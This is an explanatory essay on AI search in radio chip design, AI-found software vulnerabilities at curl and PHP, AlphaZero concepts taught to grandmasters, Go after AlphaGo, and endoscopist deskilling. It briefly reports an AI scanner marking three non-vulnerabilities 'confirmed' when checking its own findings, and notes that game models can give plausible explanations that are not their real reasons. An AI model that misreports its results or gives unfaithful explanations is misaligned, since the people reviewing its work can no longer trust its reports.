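Simulating the electromagnetic behavior of even one pattern is slow, so the group simulated a set of training patterns and used the results to train a neural network to predict a pattern's behavior from its picture. This kind of fast approximation of a simulation is called a surrogate model. The group trained a separate one for each chip size.

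The search began with 4,000 random patterns. The surrogate predicted how each would behave, and a tournament selected those closest to the target. Random changes to the winners produced 4,000 new patterns, and the cycle repeated. Engineers then ran full simulations of the most promising designs, and the group had a handful manufactured and measured.

This search covers almost none of the space. A chip 300 micrometers wide has 225 pixels and about 5 × 10^67 possible patterns, and a thousand rounds would score 4 million of them. The search works because a small change to a good pattern often produces another good one, but it may miss far better patterns that are very different from any it scores.

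Designing a chip of that size took about six minutes, about 5,000 times faster than the 21 days needed with traditional methods. The six minutes do not include simulating the training patterns and training the surrogate, but an engineer only has to do that once and can then use the surrogate for many designs.

### How well the chips work

The manufactured chips performed much as the surrogate had predicted. Uday Khankhoje, a co-author of the paper, said they "ran counter to the usual rules of thumb and human intuition."

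Sengupta described the group's work in *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2026. Citing that article, Toohey (2026) reports in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. According to AInauten's *AI Is Designing Radio Chips That Humans Couldn’t Even Imagine* (2026), one of them, a 2023 amplifier for frequencies from 30 to 100 gigahertz, set records on all three. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* makes the slightly weaker claim that the layouts match experienced engineers' designs and in some cases outperform them. The group chose which designs to build, so these chips are good evidence of what the method can achieve but not of how often it succeeds.

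Many of the algorithm's designs did not work. Sengupta told Live Science that there are pitfalls "that still require human designers to correct", and that the point was to make designers more productive, not to replace them.

Any search that relies on a surrogate can be expected to produce some failures, because picking the highest score tends to pick a design the surrogate overrates. Suppose 4,000 patterns are equally good, and the surrogate's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 decibel. The top-scoring pattern will typically look about 3.6 decibels better than it is, which is more than a factor of two in power. A full simulation would catch this before manufacture, when a failed design costs much less than it would afterward.

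The methods have changed since 2024. Sengupta's group now also uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a pattern that meets the target. Sengupta says it delivers a structure ready for manufacture "as if it were a vending machine". At the University of Southern California, Chenna has designed chips with several layers of metal, while the earlier Princeton work used one. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) credits the extra layers for much of the chips' better performance and smaller size. Smaller chips save money because chip area costs $5,000 to $200,000 per square millimeter, so a square 300 micrometers wide costs between $450 and $18,000.

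For the metal layout, AI search comes close to substituting for expertise. Engineers used to need years of practice to draw such shapes well, and that practice adds nothing to a pattern the search produces. Electronics For You notes that engineers still decide on the circuit's architecture and that the layouts must meet manufacturing and reliability requirements. But Sengupta's group has also had AI choose the circuit's arrangement and component values, so engineers may not be the ones deciding on the architecture for long.

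### Knowing that a chip works and knowing why

Sengupta's remark is too strong if taken literally. The group understands the search, which is a short loop of scoring, selecting and altering, and it understands the physics, because the equations for how metal affects a radio signal date from the nineteenth century. But nobody can explain the pattern in terms of parts that each have a function. An engineer can point to a strip of metal in an ordinary filter and say that its length sets the frequency, but the behavior of a pixelated filter may come from all the metal at once.

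Engineers could learn something about a pattern by using a fast surrogate to flip each of its 225 pixels in turn and see which ones matter. But each pixel's effect depends on the others, and there are 25,200 pairs and almost 1.9 million sets of three. Even a complete list of the important combinations would be more like a table of results than an explanation.

When an engineer wants to change a design, fast search is a pretty good replacement for understanding it, provided the surrogate is accurate for the new target too. Suppose a customer wants a filter to work at 28 gigahertz instead of 30. An engineer who knows that a strip's length sets the frequency can make the strip about 7% longer. A pixelated filter has no such strip, but the engineer can change the target and search again in minutes.

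Diagnosing a failure is harder. Suppose a chip comes back from the factory and lets through a signal it should block. The factory may have made a mistake, or the simulation may have left something out, such as the effect of a neighboring component. If engineers know what each part does, they can often reason from the symptom to the part. ZME Science warns that errors may be harder to trace and fix in AI-made designs, and that designers who rely on AI could lose the skills to step in. Searching again won't help if the simulation is at fault, because the next design will have passed the same faulty simulation.

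Understanding also helps engineers predict how a chip will behave in untested conditions. Suppose a surrogate predicts a filter's behavior at 20 frequencies. An unwanted response in a narrow band between two of them doesn't affect the filter's score, so the search doesn't rule out patterns that produce one. A conventional strip tends to have unwanted responses at known multiples of its main frequency, so engineers know where to look. With the pixelated filter, they have to measure the whole range, which is feasible for frequency alone but much less so for every combination of frequency, temperature, age and manufacturing variation.

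A circuit found by automated search can be unreliable outside the conditions in which it was tested. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart. He tested every candidate on the same physical chip, and the winning circuit came to depend on that chip's quirks. It didn't work without certain cells that had no wiring to the rest of the circuit, and it was unreliable at other temperatures or on another copy of the chip.

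The Princeton designs are probably much safer, because their search ran in simulation and so could not exploit the quirks of a particular chip. It could have exploited errors in the simulation, but then the manufactured chips would have performed differently from the predictions, and the ones the group measured did not. The parts nobody can explain are also just metal, which is easier to simulate accurately than transistors.

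Engineers can now choose designs they understand better. The Princeton group has developed a system that can either aim for the best performance or produce more conventional layouts, which Electronics For You reports are easier to analyze, debug and validate. For a medical device, it seems sensible to give up a little efficiency for a layout that engineers can repair. They should still check that a familiar-looking shape works for the usual reason, for example by simulating a longer strip to see whether the frequency falls as expected.

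### Ranked candidates and costly tests

The surrogate can score thousands of patterns in minutes, but manufacturing and measuring even one takes far longer. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, built an economic model of searches like this, with drug discovery as their main example. In it, a person's intuition or an AI gives each candidate design a probability of success. Testing a candidate costs money, and the first success earns a fixed payoff. The best strategy is to test candidates from most to least promising, stopping at the first success or when the next candidate's chance of success is too low to justify the cost of a test.

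The hazard function gives the chance that the next test succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. Agrawal and colleagues borrowed it from survival analysis, where the event is usually a death rather than a success. If h(1), h(2) and so on are the hazards of successive tests, the chance that n tests all fail is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)), and the chance of at least one success is 1 minus this product.

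Suppose only one of 1,000 designs works. That design is worth $1,000,000, and each test costs $20,000. An engineer who tests 20 designs at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Now suppose an AI ranks the designs, and there is an 80% chance that the working one is in its top 20, with each place equally likely. Testing those 20 raises the engineer's chance of success to 80%. The table shows the hazard at each test.

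| Tests that have already failed | Chance that the next random test succeeds | Chance that the next ranked test succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| 19 | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The hazard, or the chance that the next test succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, rises at first because there is only one working design and each failure leaves fewer places for it among the AI's top 20. After 20 failures, the working design could be any of the other 980, so the hazard drops to 0.1%. In Agrawal and colleagues' basic version, the hazard instead falls steadily down the ranking.

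A $20,000 test is worth running only if the hazard is at least 2%, so the engineer should test the top 20 and give up if they all fail. Because the search stops at the first success, it takes 12.4 tests and costs $248,000 on average, for an expected payoff of $800,000. Without the ranking, the engineer shouldn't run any tests.

A better ranking may lead to more tests, by revealing more candidates worth testing, or to fewer, by ruling out most of them. But if it makes an early success more likely at every stage of the search, innovation becomes what Agrawal and colleagues call "better, faster, cheaper."

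### What the model implies for testers

In the example, the AI's ranking raises the expected payoff of the first test from $1,000 to $40,000, which makes it worth hiring people who can run tests. Agrawal and colleagues call AI and testing capacity complements because improving either one increases the return on the other.

It also makes testing the bottleneck. Suppose manufacturing and measuring a chip takes 90 days. When design took 21 days, the project took 111. Cutting design to six minutes makes that step 5,000 times faster but shortens the project by only 19%, to 90 days.

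Slow tests also favor testing chips in parallel. At 90 days per test, testing one chip at a time would take about three years on average. A company would probably rather make all 20 at once, which costs $400,000 instead of $248,000 but takes only three months. If a test took a day, testing one at a time would be better, because the company could stop at the first success and use each result to improve the ranking before choosing the next candidate. Agrawal and colleagues argue that an industry can get stuck running slow tests in parallel even when fast tests in sequence would be better, because switching requires coordinated investment.

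In the model, human rankings have no inherent advantage over an AI's. An expert whose main contribution was knowing which layouts to try can lose that role to a more accurate surrogate. But Agrawal and colleagues simplify testing by assuming, in the basic version of the model, that a test never passes a bad design. A radio chip can pass every test on an engineer's list and still fail in a phone at a temperature nobody thought to test. Someone has to choose the tests, and knowing why chips of that kind fail helps a great deal, so engineers need more thorough tests the less they understand the chip.

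### If machines do the testing too

Agrawal and colleagues also consider laboratories in which an AI proposes a candidate, a robot tests it, and the result improves the AI's next proposal. They think the people who run tests would be the most obviously at risk of losing work, but chemists who choose which candidates to test would be at risk too. Demand might grow for people who build the predictive models, and for those who understand both AI and chemistry well enough to guide the whole process.

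In their later *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) describe AI as a tool for augmenting scientists rather than fully automating their work. They expect human judgment to remain indispensable in at least some stages of research, especially where data is scarce. They openly state this as an assumption, over a horizon of perhaps ten years, and the productivity gains they derive are not evidence for it.

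Digital chips are already a difficult case for the view that AI extends human expertise. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that a system from Architect Labs went from a specification to a working prototype of an AI chip in two weeks, and that no engineers took part in the design, verification or programming. Two weeks is hardly enough time to have a chip manufactured, so the prototype presumably ran on reprogrammable hardware. Digital circuits are also easier to verify automatically than radio circuits, because their outputs are ones and zeros that software can compare with the correct answers.

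TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) describes a startup whose AI agents designed a processor more than four times as efficient as a conventional core. People decided what the processor should be good at by choosing 25 test programs, and the agents could use only ten of these to tune their designs. Holding back the other 15 is a good way to check whether a design is efficient in general or only on the programs it was tuned for, and a machine can run that check without anyone understanding the processor.

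If the 25 programs don't resemble what customers will run, though, a processor could do well on all of them and still be inefficient at the work its buyers need. Running the same programs again would not reveal the problem, but someone who knew the customers might have seen it before the search began.

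## Software maintainers who receive faults found by AI

Looking for faults in a large program is a kind of diagnosis, in which the hypothesis space is every way the code could go wrong. An AI can read the code and propose dozens of possible faults at once, and the program's maintainers then have to decide which ones are real. Physicians choose to consult a system like PULSE, but maintainers can receive AI findings they didn't request, because anyone with an AI subscription can search a public program for faults and send them the results unchecked.

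The case with the fullest public record is probably curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and has more than twenty billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly writes about the AI-generated reports the project receives. In most of them, the sender claims to have found a vulnerability, meaning a fault that an attacker could exploit, rather than an ordinary bug.

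### Cheap and expensive reports

A report is quick to check when it includes a reproducer, a short script that makes the program fail. The maintainer runs the script on a standard copy of the program to see whether it fails. If the report is only a plausible description, the maintainer has to trace the code, work out whether the situation it describes can arise, and often write the missing script. If that script doesn't make the program fail, either the fault doesn't exist or the script is wrong. Daubois writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026), about the programming language PHP, that raw AI output with a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long to rule out as a real bug takes to confirm.

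A reproducer proves that a fault exists. Whether it is a vulnerability depends on whether an attacker could trigger it in realistic use and what they would gain. Daubois says reporters gloss over this more than anything else. Some of the reports PHP's team closed came from automated testing tools that ran PHP in ways no real website does.

In 2025, curl's security team had seven experienced maintainers. Stenberg writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that assessing a report took them from hours to several days and usually involved several of them. (A CVE is a vulnerability's entry in a public catalog.) In the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg adds that the fix is usually quick and that better reports take longer to assess. This makes sense because a maintainer can reject an obvious fabrication in minutes but has to work through a convincing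 report.

### The end of the bug bounty

For years, curl paid a bounty for vulnerabilities, and people began using language models to claim it. Stenberg's slides describe one such report, which attributed the fault to a function that did not exist and included a crash that never happened and a made-up debugging session. Manual do Usuário, a Brazilian technology site, quotes Stenberg as saying early on that curl had not yet seen a single valid report made with AI's help.

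Nobody knows exactly how many of the AI-written reports were false, but useful reports arrived through the same channel as useless ones. By January 2026, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish interview quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

Stenberg first tried to get senders to check their own work. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that a form asking whether the sender had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped, but not enough. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, and curl stopped paying bounties at the end of the month.

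Suppose a bounty is $500, and an AI can write a report in five minutes that has a 1 in 50 chance of describing a real vulnerability. The sender makes an average of $10 per report, or $120 an hour. If each report takes the maintainers three hours to check, they spend an average of 150 hours for every vulnerability they confirm. Even an honest sender might submit these reports if they don't care about the maintainers' time. Ending the bounty removes the sender's profit, but it also removes the reward for people who search carefully.

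### When most of the reports are accurate

Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the made-up reports have been practically gone since spring 2026. Ending the bounty may have helped, but better models probably did more. *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of an April post by Stenberg, says that maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, had noticed the same change. It also says that 15% to 16% of reports to curl turned out to be vulnerabilities.

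But curl received far more reports. It got three or four a week in September 2025 and more than one a day by May 2026. In late October it got about ten a day for a while, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026. If a report takes three hours to check, ten a day require nearly four people working full time.

In posts from May, collected with *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg describes spending almost every day on the reports, on top of already working 50-hour weeks, and fearing for the health of the other maintainers. False reports were no longer the main cause of this workload. Accurate reports can also overload a team, because each confirmed vulnerability needs a patch, an investigation of when the fault was introduced, and a detailed public notice.

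Since October 26, the curl project has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes the change entirely to the flood of reports and says that over 90% of past submissions were quickly found to be below high severity. Attackers can also read public reports, so there is good reason to keep the serious ones private.

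All this work has made curl safer. The October 14 release fixed more than twenty vulnerabilities, and the team released it a few weeks early because one of them was serious. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) says this was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. AI very likely helped find it, since Stenberg says that every one of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months involved AI.

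### Researchers who share the work

The same kind of search can help maintainers more, as the security company Aisle's work on curl shows. Over about a year, Aisle's engineers and their AI tools found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) praises the accuracy of the findings and the skilled people behind them. Aisle's employees have also written several dozen changes to curl's code.

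In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had both stopped finding anything new in curl. Aisle then sent 29 reports, and curl's maintainers confirmed six vulnerabilities, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026). Aisle does this work for free, and the title suggests that it gets publicity in return. Maintainers therefore shouldn't take an empty list from one AI as evidence that no faults remain.

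Fort describes Aisle's system as autonomous, so it is hard to say how much of this success is due to the engineers. Six out of 29 is also only slightly better than curl's usual rate. A clearer difference is that Aisle pays people who can discuss a finding with the maintainers and write the fix, while a bounty hunter who pastes in an AI's output leaves both tasks to curl. Whether AI search extends the maintainers' expertise or overwhelms it seems to depend largely on who does this work and who pays for it.

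Companies that build products on curl could pay for more of its maintenance. Stenberg has asked them to, and some have support contracts, but the project has no company or umbrella organization behind it. An AI company that scans curl without charge covers the cost of the search, which is falling, but curl's maintainers still do most of the work of checking the faults it reports.

### The PHP fixes of October 2026

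PHP runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two related flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer had noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody had found a way to exploit it. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software. The security team, which made decisions by consensus and had few people with the necessary knowledge, could not agree on a fix.

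On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under an OpenAI program. Twelve days later, it reported a way to exploit a flaw in PHP, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Calif's researchers had used AI to develop working attacks, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). The PHP team immediately made fixing the flaw its top priority.

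The maintainers already had the right suspicion but lacked the evidence to justify a risky fix. Researchers with AI supplied the proof, which makes this a good example of search extending expertise. In most of the medical cases, by contrast, the AI proposed a diagnosis and people had to test it.

The repair took much longer than the audit that prompted it. The release came 71 days after Calif's report, and several people worked on the fix full time, eventually through weekends. The flaws' identifiers leaked two days before the planned date, so the team released a day early. Daniel Scherzer submitted the final changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). The PHP Foundation had hired Scherzer the month before, on a short-term grant, to deal with reported bugs that were not vulnerabilities. A volunteer prepared installable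 packages of the new version, as EconoTimes reports in *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the fixes, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. A suspected China-linked group used an AI-assisted attack to take over 25 servers and break into a network affiliated with the US government, as The Hacker News reports in *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Mass break-ins did not follow, though, and by December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The limited damage is weak evidence that it had, since the rush to install the fixes may have prevented more.

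One of the October fixes was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP corrected it in November along with other critical flaws. The team had spent ten weeks on the October release, so the final rush may not have caused the mistake. Even experts with plenty of help can get a repair wrong when the fault is in code that nearly everything else in the program depends on.

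### Letting AI do the filtering

Maintainers could also use AI to check the reports. PHP's team already uses Daybreak Red, a restricted OpenAI tool, to test whether a reported attack works, group reports with the same cause and suggest which to read first. A person still decides every case. Between July 1 and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports. It has not said how often the tool's assessments were right or how much time they saved.

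Better evidence comes from curl, whose maintainers have recorded their verdicts on several AI searches. The best-documented is by OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans projects that sign up and sends reproducers with its findings. In November it reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. In the May scan with Claude Mythos, the AI rechecked each finding against the code and labeled five "confirmed". According to Stenberg's weekly email of June 12, 2026, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits also spent a week on curl, apparently using OpenAI's models.

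| Search of curl in 2026 | Findings reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Share confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Trail of Bits engineer, June | 22 | 1 | 5% |
| Aisle, August | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| OSS-Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 11% |

The Trail of Bits figure is not quite comparable because the engineer may not have presented all 22 findings as vulnerabilities. In the Mythos scan, three of the five "confirmed" findings described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions. The same AI checked its own findings and did not remove these three, as one would expect if it makes the same mistakes when checking as when searching.

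*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that only 5 of the scanner's 45 findings (11%) were vulnerabilities, but another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 41 (91%) identified a real fault. AI can apparently now filter out most faults that don't exist. It is much worse at judging which faults matter, though Stenberg says that human reporters are bad at this too. The 11% also depends on curl's own rules, which the team had recently tightened. A scanner with more detailed instructions about those rules might do better.

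Using AI to discard reports would be riskier than using it to sort them. Suppose 300 reports arrive in a month, 45 of them describe vulnerabilities, and each takes three hours to check. An AI filter that removes 5% of the vulnerabilities and 80% of the other reports would cut the work from 900 hours to about 280. It would also discard about two vulnerabilities a month, which attackers with a similar AI could still find. If the AI only sorted the reports, maintainers would eventually see those two but save much less time.

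Some of OSS-Scanner's proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. One of the 45 findings listed curl's correct behavior as a vulnerability, and the recommended change would have introduced that flaw.

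## Chess grandmasters learning from AlphaZero, and skill after long use of AI

Physicians using PULSE and maintainers reading OSS-Scanner's reports could see an AI's answer to the case they were working on. Chess and Go professionals mostly use AI to study, then play tournaments without it, so their games show whether people can learn something lasting from a search far too large to follow.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses the network to explore possible moves and replies. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people did not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

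### Finding concepts in the network

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, one per neuron. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, which is a set of weights, one per neuron. A high weighted sum of the numbers means that the concept is present.

For a familiar concept, people can label positions that contain it, and a computer can work out the weights. Nobody can label positions for an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search instead. The search prefers one line of play and rates others worse, presumably for a reason. They looked for the smallest weights that give the preferred line a higher sum than the worse lines at every step. In symbols, they minimized ‖v‖₁, the total size of the weights, subject to

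v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the neurons' values along the preferred line and a worse one. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality runs the other way.

In a made-up network with three neurons, the preferred line might give the values (4, 2, 7) and then (5, 1, 7), while a worse line gives (1, 3, 7) and then (2, 1, 8). A weight of 1 on the first neuron and 0 on the others produces sums of 4 and 5 for the preferred line and 1 and 2 for the worse one, so the first neuron may represent the reason for the preference. One layer of the real network has 16,384 neurons, and keeping the weights small excludes most of them from the concept.

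Schut and colleagues searched for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in its training. They took two versions that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions disagreed about the best move.

The researchers also had to choose which layers of AlphaZero's network to examine. In one late layer, describing positions from AlphaZero's games took 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. AlphaZero's games therefore seem to contain something that grandmasters' games do not, although an extra direction may not correspond to a useful idea.

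### Two filters

For each candidate concept, Schut and colleagues collected positions in which the same weights separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. These positions illustrate the concept and work as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

The first filter kept only concepts that another AI could learn, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20% of a concept's puzzles. Schut and colleagues trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others it had not seen. With training on the concept's puzzles, the student soon reached a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less.

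The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

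Neither filter involved a person. A network may be able to learn something that people can't, and an idea may be rare in grandmasters' games because they know it and dislike it. Only a test with strong players could show whether the remaining concepts were both new to people and learnable.

### The test with four grandmasters

All four participants held or had held world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

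| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error seems to be a mistake. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts and fell on 2, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors from zero. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but the corrected figure doesn't practically rule it out as the reported one would.

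The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that after seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster might simply look harder for strange moves. They doubt this explains much, because players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. A control like the one they used for their AI student would have helped, with other grandmasters studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. If those grandmasters had improved just as much, the specific concepts would not have mattered.

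In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. This leaves White better because the pawn advance exposed Black's king, and the same sacrifice would lose otherwise. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the grandmaster could learn a new use for it here, which is to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice.

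In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero sacrifices a pawn right in front of its own king as part of its plan. The grandmaster called the idea useful but "not natural". The grandmaster's score on the puzzles for this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

The new puzzles tested whether the grandmasters could apply what they had learned, and their comments suggest they could also explain individual plans. It is less clear whether they understood the concepts. Even Schut and colleagues find it hard to say exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

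Still, the grandmasters probably recovered some understanding without following the search. They saw a few of its lines, chosen to illustrate one idea at a time. This was possible because AlphaZero could produce many examples and mark the grandmasters' answers, and they were already near the limit of human chess skill. Engineers could try something similar with the models used to design radio chips they cannot explain, but those chip layouts may not share any ideas that a person could learn.

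Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that human concepts could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of another grandmaster-level network, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in its deeper layers. This may mean that strong play depends on ideas that people lack, or that the deeper layers hold familiar ideas in a form the test could not detect.

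Game-playing models can now also explain their moves in English, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Learning from these explanations would be much easier than studying unlabeled puzzles. But a model can give a convincing explanation that isn't the real reason for its move, so players would still need new puzzles to test whether they had learned anything from it.

### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

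The evidence from Go covers far more than four people. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and within about a year players could study with similar programs at home.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analyzed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. They scored the quality of each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by subtracting the player's chance of winning after the move from the chance after KataGo's preferred move, then subtracting that difference from 100%. If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the quality is 97%.

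A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence never seen before in the researchers' records. A game that first departs from recorded sequences at move 10 scores 50, and one that does so at move 25 scores 35.

The quality of human Go players' moves barely changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo's win, then rose sharply, as did their novelty. The move that made a game new was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves before superhuman AI, but only about 0.09 points worse afterward. Players had apparently become much better at choosing new moves.

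But novel moves can directly explain very little of the overall improvement, because each game has at most one among the first 60 moves, and the other moves also improved by about 0.6 points. Leaving known paths may lead to better moves later in the game, but Shin and colleagues say they have not established whether novelty caused the improvement.

The timing suggests that AI was responsible, and an earlier study by Shin and others offers a better test. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe how Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. (Army life may also have left them less time to practice.)

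### More understanding or more memorization?

Professionals could have improved by memorizing the AI's moves. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) note that human moves have matched a strong program's much more often since 2017, and suggest that people may be copying its solutions.

Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games are new by move 21, so a player can hardly have memorized the answer to the exact position. Replies to opponents who had just departed from the AI's preferred line improved too.

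These tests make it very unlikely that players only memorized whole sequences. They are weaker evidence that players didn't memorize smaller patterns, such as a good response in one corner, which a player can reuse when the rest of the board is different. A move copied from the AI's second choice would also count as different from its first choice. But players still have to judge when a pattern fits, and doing this well in new positions is part of understanding the game. Measuring the quality and novelty of moves doesn't show whether players can explain them.

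*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) suggests that the change was limited. Across 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, the mix of opening moves shifted abruptly around 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. Shin and colleagues count any new sequence as novel, while Beheim mainly compares the first few moves, so players probably found new variations within openings they already used. Programs that had never seen a human game also arrived at many of the openings people had worked out over centuries, which suggests that those openings were already good.

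The middle of the game has also changed. Professionals now play positions where different parts of the board depend more on one another, closer to the positions in games between engines. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence by placing an extra stone at random and having KataGo estimate how the likely owner of each area changed. If many areas shift together, a player can't settle one fight without affecting the others.

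The increase began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo, so superhuman AI cannot have caused all of it. Professionals still make more errors as fights accumulate, while engines' error rates stay low. Players have learned to enter more complicated positions, but they don't handle them as well as the programs they learned from.

### Endoscopists working without the AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the video during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how endoscopists who regularly used such a system performed when it was off.

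The data come from four centers in Poland between September 2021 and March 2022. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the centers introduced AI in late 2021, after which the colonoscopies that would use it were chosen at random. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, covering 1,443 patients.

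Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of patients they examined without it afterward. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

That would mean finding an adenoma in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients. According to a comment published with the study and quoted by Scimex, this is the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after regular reliance on a tool.

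The study is observational, though, and other things may have changed during those months. Random assignment makes colonoscopies with and without AI comparable after AI was introduced, but it doesn't make them comparable to colonoscopies done before. Patients in the second period might have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, especially since the pandemic was still affecting who came to hospitals. Endoscopists might also have been busier and more tired. A comparison group of centers that never introduced AI would have helped rule out some of these explanations.

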